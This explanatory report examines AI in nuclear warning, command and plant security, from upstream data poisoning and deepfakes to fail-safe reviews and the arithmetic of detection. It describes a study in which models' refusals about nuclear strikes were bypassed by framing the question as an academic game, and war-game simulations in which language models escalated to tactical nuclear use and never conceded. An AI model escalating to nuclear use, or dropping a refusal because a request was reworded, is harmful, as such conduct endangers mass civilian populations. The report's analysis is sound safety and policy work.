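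The briefing itself can also mislead. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) worried that a language model could instantly produce detailed, polished reports. A president might assume that staff had thought hard about the contents, much as Ashmere's supervisor trusted a fluent report about a deer. Another expert noted that leaders would choose among prepared options without knowing how to adjust them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written menus that omit the more creative options.

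In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. The military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

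The story relies on unnamed sources, and nobody was considering a nuclear strike. People eventually caught the mistake, but they presumably had much longer than half an hour to do so, and the report had already got past several people who could have stopped it.

### Corrupting the data upstream

An attacker could influence the command network without reaching it, by interfering with a sensor, a database or an outside source that feeds it. As one expert told Shaw and colleagues, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Learned detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs and data poisoning, as Ashmere's cameras are.

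Suppose Corland's program compares the heat from a suspected launch with a library of past launches. Somebody who altered the library could make the program mistake a harmless event for a missile, or the reverse. The software that tracks the object, writes the summary and suggests a response could work correctly and still pass the error on to the leader, just as one bad sensor could cause errors on three of Ashmere's screens at once.

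Shaw and colleagues cite Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who expects that putting false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. Better defences could prove him wrong. One proposed defence is a cryptographic record of exactly which data a model was trained on, which would expose later tampering but not data that was false from the start.

### Deceiving the people in the chain

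Some attacks would use AI to deceive people directly. The experts described campaigns against a president's whole information environment, through social media, news and faked audio or video of trusted colleagues. False information might lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened, doubt a real warning, or doubt that the country's own forces were ready and loyal.

AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. These leaders were not responding to missile warnings, which come through protected military channels. But over days or weeks, leaders form a view of whether an enemy is likely to attack, and much of the information that shapes this view comes from outside those channels.

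Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In a crisis, a leader who no longer trusts video or phone calls might dismiss a rival's genuine message that a launch was an accident.

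Attackers could also target many people below the leader at once. One expert described "digital decimation", a campaign that would be prepared over years and, when activated, would reduce a state's ability to retaliate by 10% or more. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president, suggested creating false online profiles of people such as missile officers. If someone approached the decoys, the real officers would be warned.

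### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Shaw and colleagues say human control of nuclear decisions may be "necessary but insufficient". It guards against a software fault launching a weapon, but a leader may still make what some of their experts called "good decisions based on bad information."

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that accurate information may not be enough either. They point to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of deaths. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, sparing American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

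When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked better by comparison. A program that drafts options could raise support for a strike in the same way by adding an extreme option to the list, even if every casualty estimate were correct.

The experiment didn't involve AI, and the participants were members of the public with no advisers and nothing at stake. It is good evidence that the options people are offered can change their decisions, but only indirect evidence about how a president would respond to an AI briefing.

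AI Frontiers is probably right to doubt that leaders would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But this doesn't answer Slovic and Lin, because a leader who has read only the machine's summary may have no separate judgement.

### The case for better warning

AI could also prevent a nuclear war by exposing a false alarm. A large-scale nuclear attack has never happened, so every past warning of one was wrong. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could look for signs of a faulty sensor, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that well-designed automation could give leaders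 more time.

A program could correctly identify a missile launch and still be unable to distinguish a test from an attack. China, for example, carried out a missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). As Agahi points out, determining whether such a launch is a test or an attack requires political and military context that the program may lack.

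Training the AI is also difficult because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers would need artificial ones, and one of NTI's experts urged great care in making and checking them. Chatham House adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A program trained on peacetime data could therefore be least reliable when forces start moving.

Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote. Suppose Corland uses three, each of which mistakes one false alarm in 100 for an attack. If their errors are independent, a majority will mistake a false alarm for an attack only about three times in 10,000. Shared errors would undo this benefit, as with Ashmere's two layers of cameras. If all three models had learned from the same artificial attacks, the rate could stay at one in 100.

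People disagree about how soon any of this will matter. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that using AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judge that this use is now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI in the cybersecurity of command systems. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step.

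Their reassessment suggests that an imminent overhaul of US nuclear command is less likely, but the case of the Chinese ship shows that AI in ordinary intelligence work can cause a nuclear scare by itself. Priorities may also be shifting. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other data to identify threats.

### Fail-safe reviews

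In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposed a new kind of check for every nuclear-armed state. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination, repeated periodically, of how well a state protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. With AI included, reviewers would need to find out where a state uses it, from intelligence analysis and targeting to decision support, and what new weaknesses it brings. They would also have to question three assumptions behind earlier reviews:

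- systems behave largely as their designers intended;
- human judgement remains central to decisions;
- engineers can test the technology adequately.

NTI wants the reviewers to be independent. They would probably be security-cleared citizens from outside the commands that run the weapons, since no state is likely to show its warning system to foreigners. Finding them could be hard because, as NTI notes, developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years could also miss several versions of a model, so a major update should trigger a new review.

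The reviews could make the promises of human control more concrete. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn human control from a principle into operational safeguards. Perry World House sees AI as an area where rivals might cooperate at a bad time for arms control. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Rivals could at least compare how they conduct their reviews without revealing what they found.

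### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Each model played 14 roles, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows the share of those roles in which the model reached each level.

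| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, both sides made at least nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. The widely repeated claim that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time is therefore misleading. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could escalate a crisis but not calm it.

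The more worrying results are that no model ever made a concession and that deadlines seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its roles in open-ended games and in all of its roles in games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Every game produced a winner, which may have made compromise less attractive. Stronger models have since replaced the three tested. How a model behaves when playing a president is also weak evidence of how one would behave when summarising radar data for a human.

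*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a simpler test of whether the language of a prompt affects the decision. Nine models each read about nine rounds of a growing conflict and chose the last move. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game with no possible retaliation, so the test removed the main reason for restraint in a real crisis. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. If a military relied on a model's refusals as a safeguard, a change of wording could remove that safeguard.

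### What a civil site can do that a warning centre can't

Ashmere's operators may handle 180 alarms in one windy shift, so they and their managers can learn from mistakes. Corland's leader may never face a serious warning, and the first could be the only one. Decades without a wrong decision would therefore be weak evidence of how the leader and the program would perform together.

Relative to the difficulty of the decision, a leader with 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear warning has much less time than an operator with under a minute to assess a fence alarm. The operator only has to decide whether to send guards, who can turn back. The leader has to judge an enemy's intentions, consult advisers and perhaps give an order that nobody can reverse.

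Ashmere can run a realistic test by asking someone to climb the fence. Corland can feed simulated attacks into its computers and rehearse the response, but it can't stage a nuclear attack or reproduce the fear of a real one. Its exercises would mainly cover attacks that its planners had imagined.

Secrecy makes it harder for nuclear-armed states to learn from one another. Plants can compare faults in a shared product, and a regulator can inspect every plant, but nuclear-armed states hide the weaknesses of their warning systems. Corland might learn most from a false alarm described in a rival's classified files. This makes the advice to start with a small pilot and expand it as results come in less useful here, since a warning program could run beside the old system for 20 years without encountering a single real attack.

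## How is a proposed AI system assessed before it is deployed?

Unlike a warning centre, a power plant can test, restrict or reject a new AI system before relying on it for security. No single official procedure covers how a nuclear site should do this, but existing methods can be combined into six steps: define the task, rate the consequences of failure, list what could go wrong, choose controls, decide who accepts the remaining risk, and agree on the conditions for reopening the decision.

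Ashmere is considering software that would monitor 40 indoor cameras around its vital area, learn how people normally move there and flag anything unusual, such as someone repeatedly returning to a locked store. Baweja and colleagues name Actuate, Verkada and BriefCam as companies that advertise such software.

### Defining the task

Ashmere first writes down what the software is for and how staff do the job now. One officer glances at the screens between other duties, and guards walk the corridors twice a shift. The software's task needs to be specific enough for the plant to measure and compare with this arrangement. "Catch insiders" is too vague, so a better task is "tell the officer within five minutes when somebody lingers at a store door without a work order."

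Defining the task precisely may also show that the plant doesn't need AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cite the engineering rule that technology should be as simple as possible so that engineers can work out how it might fail. A switch on a store door can signal that the door is open, and a switch on the Doel valve could have signalled that the valve was open. When Ashmere assesses the software's benefits, it should count only what the software adds to such devices.

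### Rating consequence and autonomy

The three regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how far the software acts by itself. Ashmere's systems might fit as follows:

| | A person can check the output before acting | The software acts with little or no time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure matters little | Suggesting which cameras need cleaning | Adjusting the heating in the visitor centre |
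| Failure could seriously affect safety or security | Flagging unusual movement near the vital area | Dismissing fence alarms |

The last of these needs the most scrutiny, because the program has to work unless a more dependable system can make up for its failure. The two columns differ in whether somebody has time to check the software's output. An officer with one flag an hour can watch the video and decide. With 30 flags waiting, the same officer may accept whatever the software suggests, and a tool that Ashmere bought for advice is then making the decisions. The plant should therefore rate the software according to how officers would use it on the busiest shift.

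An apparently harmless system can also cause trouble indirectly. The regulators give the example of software that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which leads to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns. Each shutdown can trip the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to operate more often than they should.

The US regulator has been exploring a finer scale for software that monitors the condition of equipment. Slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) list four factors: how important the equipment is to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if the software failed, and how well proven the technology is. The last factor would help Ashmere too, since a new kind of model deserves more scrutiny than an established one that does the same job.

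### Listing failures and attacks

Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) is a method for working out how digital equipment could contribute to an accident or a successful attack. Sandia National Laboratories developed it with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, by combining two older techniques.

The first technique in HAZCADS is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event through the combinations of failures that could cause it. This suits pumps and cables, which usually either work or don't. Software can do harm even when it runs exactly as built, so HAZCADS adds Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. This second technique considers, for each command in a system, what would happen if it were missing, wrong, early or late.

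For Ashmere's fence, the unwanted event is that an intruder gets through the barriers before the guards arrive. The important command is the call to the guards. It could be missing because the alarm program dismissed the alarm, late because the alarm sat in a queue, or wrong because the guards went to another stretch of fence. Analysts add these possibilities to the fault tree beside ordinary breakdowns. As *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees* explains, they can then sort the resulting combinations by the parts involved:

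- *physical only*: a broken cable silences the fence sensor while ice covers the camera;
- *digital only*: the program labels the climber "animal" and dismisses the alarm;
- *mixed*: a floodlight fails, and the program misses the climber in the dark.

The digital failure stands out because it takes only one wrong label, which an attacker might be able to cause without touching anything on site. If Ashmere stops the program from dismissing alarms, the operator would also have to make a mistake for the intruder to get through. The tree shows the value of that change before anyone has measured the program's accuracy.

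The method came from work on control equipment, which sends commands to valves and motors. Most security AI only gives information to people, so the analysts have to trace how a misleading label could lead an operator not to send a command. The team also needs someone who knows how learned models fail, or the tree will omit those failures.

HAZCADS was meant to fill a gap in US practice. McCrory (2018), presenting the method for Sandia, noted that US rules require each plant to submit a computer security plan, but that the guides for writing one gave no effective way to base it on risk. Sandia has since helped the NRC draft a guide for newer reactors that sets out three tiers of analysis. Designers first establish which consequences the reactor's physics would prevent whatever an attacker did to the computers. They then look for routes by which an attacker could reach the plant's functions,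 and finally choose protections for individual systems. Relying on the reactor's physics can save a lot of effort in protecting against sabotage, but it doesn't prevent the theft of stored nuclear material.

### PNNL's seven principles at work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out what makes an AI system trustworthy. Baweja and colleagues used its principles to assess each of their six groups of uses. Team members first assessed the risks separately, to avoid swaying one another, then discussed the differences in their results until they agreed. They turned the outcome into a checklist for each group, with one line for each of seven principles.

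Before a site reaches the checklist for behaviour observation, it has to define normal behaviour, connect the software to its existing monitoring without leaving gaps, decide who will respond to alerts, and complete a privacy assessment and a legal review. Normal behaviour is hard to define because it can change. During a refuelling shutdown, hundreds of contractors might work in Ashmere's corridors at night, and software trained on quieter nights would flag them constantly. Switching it off for the shutdown would leave the plant without it when the most unfamiliar people are on site.

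The table applies the seven lines to the video software. The middle column summarizes PNNL's advice, and the last column gives one way Ashmere could follow it.

| Principle | PNNL's advice | What would change at Ashmere |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A formal procedure for investigating alerts | The shift supervisor closes each alert with a written reason or passes it to the insider threat officer |
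| Fairness | Several reviewers with different backgrounds | Two people, one of whom knows the work being done, must agree before an alert goes on anyone's record |
| Privacy | Collect only what security needs | The canteen cameras stay out of the system, and it deletes footage without alerts after 30 days |
| Security and abuse prevention | Safeguards against targeting individuals | Nobody can search for a named employee without approval from outside the security department |
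| Explainability | Show the behaviour that caused the alert | An alert reads "stood at store door three times in an hour", with no label such as "suspicious" |
| Safety | Keep older methods and practise them | Guards still walk the corridors, and the software is off for one shift a month |
| Performance | Adjustable thresholds and regular calibration | One named engineer can change the threshold, after replaying recordings of staged incidents |

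Some of these lines would take more staff time than they appear to. If the software raises 20 alerts a day and two people each spend six minutes on every alert, the fairness line takes four hours of staff time a day. But the reviewers could prevent harm. PNNL's study warns that such systems may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious, whereas a colleague would know, for example, that a certain technician always paces while thinking.

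The lines can also conflict. Deleting footage after 30 days protects privacy, but an investigator who discovers a slow theft after three months will find most of the evidence gone. Ashmere could delete the video but keep a short written record of door openings for longer, which would preserve some of the evidence while revealing less about people's daily habits.

The performance line calls for "manageable" false positive rates without giving a number, so Ashmere has to set its own limit on false alarms. It should set that limit before seeing the supplier's results, because it would otherwise be tempted to call whatever rate the software achieves manageable.

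### Limits that don't depend on the model

The three regulators suggest surrounding an AI component with simpler equipment that restricts what the component can do. If every output it can produce is safe, an unexpected failure matters much less. One such limit is letting Ashmere's fence program sort alarms but not dismiss them. A fixed rule could also move an alarm to the top of the list whenever two neighbouring fence sensors trigger within five seconds of each other, regardless of how the program classifies the video.

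The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs a project called RegLab in which regulators, operators and technology firms work through an imaginary proposal together. Its first full cycle considered AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. Participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined it in depth over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

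The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* call for AI systems to explain their outputs, but conclude that explanations alone are not enough where a failure could have serious safety consequences, and that defence in depth remains fundamental. One suggestion is to have fixed rules or a physics model confirm what the AI reports. Another is to stop the AI from operating in conditions unlike those in its training data.

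The group also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and responded by insisting on varied, redundant barriers. At Ashmere, a manager may similarly propose cutting the corridor patrols if the video software does well for a year. The patrols are one of the controls that made the software acceptable, so the plant would need a new assessment before removing them.

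### Rating the evidence

Ashmere now has a list of risks and controls, but it also needs to know how much evidence supports each claim about the software. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), a poster from Sandia, proposes rating seven qualities from 1 to 4. The last column shows the ratings Ashmere might give the video software after reading the supplier's documents.

| Quality | Level 1 | Level 4 | Ashmere's rating |
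|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Accuracy and uncertainty known with high confidence | 2 |
| Robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing | 2 |
| Bias | Not considered | Staff look for it actively and keep errors to a minimum | 1 |
| Transparency | A black box | Users can predict accurately how it behaves | 2 |
| Security | Unknown | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity | 2 |
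| Safety | Unknown | Possible misuse accounted for and tracked | 2 |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task | 3 |

Ashmere can use the ratings to decide what to ask for next. Nobody has examined whether the software flags some groups of staff more than others, so the supplier or the plant has to do that before the software monitors real employees. Averaging the seven ratings would hide this gap, because the average of 2 makes the software look merely immature. A product could score 4 on six qualities and 1 on security, averaging almost 3.6, and still be unfit for a nuclear site. Minimum levels for each quality would be safer, but the poster's summary doesn't set any.

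### Accepting the risk and reopening the decision

Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it. The supplier and the manager who proposed the project both benefit if the system is approved, so neither should decide. Ashmere's site director could sign a short statement listing the remaining risks, the controls that keep them acceptable and any objections from the assessors. The regulator can still disagree. The three regulators also warn that approval in one country doesn't oblige another to accept a similar system.

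RegLab's participants saw advantages in giving regulators live access to plant data, but worried that it might change who is legally responsible. If a regulator's screen shows an anomaly and the regulator doesn't call the plant, the operator may later argue that the regulator knew about it.

An approval is only as good as the conditions that the assessors examined. Ashmere could agree in advance to reopen the decision if:

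- the supplier changes the model, or the plant retrains it;
- the plant moves the software to another building or gives it a new task;
- the number of alerts doubles or halves without an obvious reason;
- managers remove a patrol, a reviewer or another control;
- the government revises its description of the attackers that the plant must withstand.

The regulators illustrate the second trigger with a program that detects fire in an ordinary building. Moving it to a room with safety equipment matters even if the change seems small, because the program may never have been trained on a room like that. The last trigger matters because attackers also have AI. Nilsson (2025), a former director of the IAEA's nuclear security office, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that national and site threat assessments must account for AI that helps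 attackers find gaps.

### What is binding in late 2026

Very little of this assessment is compulsory. Each country is responsible for its own nuclear security, and the main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, was last amended in 2005. National rules bind operators, but most documents specifically about AI are advice or research.

| Document or method | Status | What it adds |
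|---|---|---|
| Physical protection convention and its 2005 amendment | Binding on states that have joined | The basic duties of a national security system |
| US computer security rule | Binding on US plants | A required security plan |
| NIST's framework and PNNL's checklists | Voluntary | Ethical and organisational questions |
| The three regulators' joint paper | Expressly neither a requirement nor guidance | A rating by consequence and autonomy |
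| IAEA's 2025 deployment publication | General guidance | Advice and experience across a plant's life |
| RegLab's mock case | An exercise | One argument covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment |
| HAZCADS | A method that sites can choose | Combinations of physical and digital failures |
| Trust maturity levels | A research proposal | A way to grade the evidence |

The IAEA wrote its deployment guidance for nuclear power plants in general, so a site that stores plutonium would have to adapt it. The agency has also started a research project on protecting AI itself. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* says the project is to develop training, tools that use AI to assess security, and ways to find and fix weaknesses in nuclear AI systems. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to propose work, so plants probably won't be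 able to use the results for some time.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks at how a plant uses AI in activities the agency already regulates, rather than treating AI as a separate technology. Its staff spent more than a year checking the existing regulations and over 500 guides against possible uses of AI. In October 2024 they reported that the rules were generally sufficient but needed clarification in some areas. A few months later, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering more specific requirements.

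Those requirements were still taking shape in 2026. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a rehearsal in which two national laboratories and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to prepare and evaluate a mock application for AI used in safety. A draft report was on the agenda of an NRC symposium in March 2026, and in May the agency was still developing a framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors equipment. The NRC's *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated in November, still describes the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future guidance.

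The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Super Intelligence* explains that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to start replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its publications. The new term covers the same technologies, so a plant's ordinary video software could now appear in official documents as super intelligence.

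A US plant therefore has to show how its AI fits rules that mostly predate it. The three regulators describe doing this with a gap analysis. The plant lists every standard that applies to the equipment, marks the parts that don't work for a learned model, and finds another way to control the risk in each gap. For example, a standard might be written for software that behaves the same way until somebody edits its code, but retraining a model can change its behavior without any such edit.

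### Where the methods fall short

Ashmere cannot use any of these methods to work out how likely its AI is to fail. Engineers can often estimate the probability of each branch of a fault tree for equipment such as pumps, because thousands of similar pumps have run for years. The regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. A completed checklist can also create false confidence. Ashmere could tick all seven lines for software that misses half of the staged incidents, as long as it had a procedure for testing and calibration. Measured failure rates have to come from trials, and they apply only to the conditions that the plant tested.

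Experts who assess a system separately can still overlook the same thing if they have similar backgrounds. PNNL's study has three authors from one laboratory, and it presents the agreed checklists without showing where the assessors had disagreed. Its closing advice on nuclear material accounting repeats the advice on access control, including testing in different environmental conditions, which makes little sense for a database. This is only an editing error, but it suggests that someone who didn't help write an assessment should read it.

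RegLab drew on a wider range of people, though only about 30 attended its Toronto workshop in October 2025, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. Ashmere could add a night-shift guard and an outside tester to its panel and keep each person's rating on file. If two people rate the risk of an attack as low and the tester rates it as very high, a compromise rating of "medium" loses the most useful information, which is whatever the tester knows.

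Safety and security reviewers may also have conflicting requirements. A safety reviewer wants detailed records of every mistake the software makes, available to anyone who might learn from them. A security reviewer wants those records restricted because they reveal the plant's blind spots. Reviewers working separately could each approve their half of the project and leave staff with instructions they can't follow. RegLab's combined case lets people see the conflict while they can still settle it, for instance by sharing the types of error widely and keeping the camera locations secret. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2025) planned to cover AI and cyber security in later cycles, in 2026 and 2027.

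### Are the thresholds slipping?

Every assessment needs a threshold, a level of risk above which the system should not be deployed. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military and national security uses of AI are weakening the thresholds established in the nuclear age. They write for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

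Khlaaf and Myers West look to Chauncey Starr as a model for assessing risk. Starr was an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, close to the everyday risks people already accept. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now both measure the risks and decide which are acceptable, and that fear of losing a race with China discourages governments from objecting.

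They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In engineering, it means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Some AI developers apply it to broad claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell Ashmere that its model has a safety case even if nobody has considered whether the model can recognise a person crawling through snow.

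Older engineering standards are far more specific. Safety integrity levels state how often a protective system may fail when it is needed:

| Level | Permitted failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Ashmere's fence program falls within the lowest level if it misses 5% of ordinary climbers, but it doesn't reach any level if it misses 64% to 92% of climbers in patterned clothing. A failure rate is also less informative when an attacker can choose the circumstances, so the plant would need a separate figure for each kind of attack it expects.

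Delaying deployment is also risky, because an insider may succeed while a committee is still discussing software that could have helped. The three regulators accept that a benefit can outweigh the risk of failure. In their example, a machine takes over hazardous work inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The risk that the machine damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' exposure to radiation.

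Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for AI because software fails in different and less predictable ways. Ashmere's fence program, for example, could outperform the operators on average and still miss most intruders in patterned clothing. But the operators cope badly on windy nights, and refusing any comparison with them would ignore that. Comparing people and software separately for each kind of attack accounts for both problems.

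The harm from delay also depends on what the plant does in the meantime. If Ashmere has 40 windy nights a year and changes nothing, waiting a year means 40 nights of poor protection. It could instead triple the number of operators on those nights, which would be expensive but need no new technology. Or it could approve the program only for sorting alarms, with an end date, and decide later whether to let it dismiss them. Either option would weaken the case for lowering the threshold to save time.

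The evidence that thresholds are already being relaxed comes mainly from the military. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a Pentagon task force that was meant to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. They warn that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, but they don't show that a nuclear regulator has relaxed a limit because of AI. Part of their case rests on doubts about what AI can do, which have become less convincing since April 2025. Their point about who sets the threshold doesn't depend on those doubts, because a very capable program can still fail more often than is acceptable at a nuclear site.

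## How can tests show whether AI makes a facility more secure?

AI software makes a plant more secure if the plant is more likely to stop an attacker with the software than without it. That also depends on the plant's sensors, operators, barriers and guards, so software that recognises people well on test video doesn't necessarily improve security. A useful test therefore measures the whole physical protection system with and without the AI. Gordon and Wyss (2005) saw a similar need at Sandia when they compared ways of calculating how the computers that run security equipment affect a site's overall protection.

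The comparison has to include whatever the plant gives up for the AI. If Ashmere removes an operator to pay for its fence program, it should compare the old site with that operator to the new site without that operator.

### Interrupting and stopping an attacker

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international training course, gives the standard relation:

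effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards arrive to make the attackers stop and fight before they can finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then capture or kill the attackers, or that the attackers surrender or flee.

Guards can interrupt an attack only if it is detected early enough. In training slides for Sandia, Mark Snell (2014) describes an attack on a site whose guards need 120 seconds to respond. The chances of detection at the first four points on the attackers' route are 10%, 10%, 60% and 10%, which gives a 71% chance of detecting the attackers in time. The next sensor has a 70% chance of detecting them, but it doesn't improve the chance of interruption because by then they need only 105 seconds to finish.

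Replacing that late sensor with a perfect AI camera would leave the figure at 71%. Using AI to raise detection at the first point from 10% to 90% would increase the figure to about 97%. Where a plant installs the AI can therefore matter more than how accurate it is.

The guards' ability to defeat attackers matters just as much. In another of Snell's examples, four guards face seven attackers and have a 6% chance of winning, so the security system would be only 6% effective even if the guards were certain to interrupt the attack. A plant that cut its guard force to pay for better detection could be far less secure.

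A site's overall rating is the figure for its weakest route. If Ashmere improves its fence but its delivery gate is weaker, the rating doesn't change, because a well-informed attacker will use the gate.

The formula is a simplification. Both probabilities must describe the same attack. According to the Sandia course, analysts now simulate a detailed scenario instead of relying on the course's classroom shortcut. Replacing numbers with words can also mislead. In Snell's example, three steps each have a 55% chance of success and are rated "medium". Their combined score is also "medium", although the chance that all three succeed is only 17%.

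### An AI filter at the fence

Snell also splits detection into sensing and assessment, which makes it possible to see what an AI filter changes. Suppose that on a calm night, Ashmere's sensors pick up 95% of intruders and its operators correctly assess 95% of the resulting alarms. The chance of detecting an intruder is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The plant then installs a filter that passes 98% of real alarms to the operators.

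The table assumes that guards arrive in time whenever an operator recognises an intruder, and that they then stop the intruder 90% of the time.

| Conditions | Sensing | Filter | Assessment | Intruder detected | Intruder stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm night, no filter | 0.95 | None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Calm night, filter | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Busy night, no filter | 0.95 | None | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
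| Busy night, filter restores attention | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Busy night, filter doesn't restore attention | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The filter does slight harm on a calm night, because it can discard real alarms but can't create any. On a busy night it helps a good deal if operators use the time it saves to look more carefully. Raising their assessment from 80% to about 82% is enough to offset the harm. But operators may instead come to rely on the filter, so Ashmere has to measure how well they assess alarms while it is running.

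The NRC uses "detection" to mean sensing alone, while the US Department of Energy also includes assessment, according to Steven Horowitz's *Topical Report for DMA* (2026). On Ashmere's busy night without the filter, detection is therefore 95% by the NRC's definition and 76% by the department's. A buyer should ask which definition a supplier is using.

### Sixty seconds to decide

On Ashmere's north side, the barriers delay an intruder for 300 seconds after the alarm, a minute less than elsewhere. The guards need 240 seconds to respond, so the operator can take at most 60 seconds to assess the alarm. If the operator decides in 30 seconds, the guards have 30 seconds to spare.

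Suppose the plant adds a review step in which the operator reads the program's explanation and a colleague confirms the decision. If this raised assessment time from 30 to 75 seconds, the guards would arrive 15 seconds late. Even if the review made every decision correct, the chance of interrupting an intruder on that route would fall to zero.

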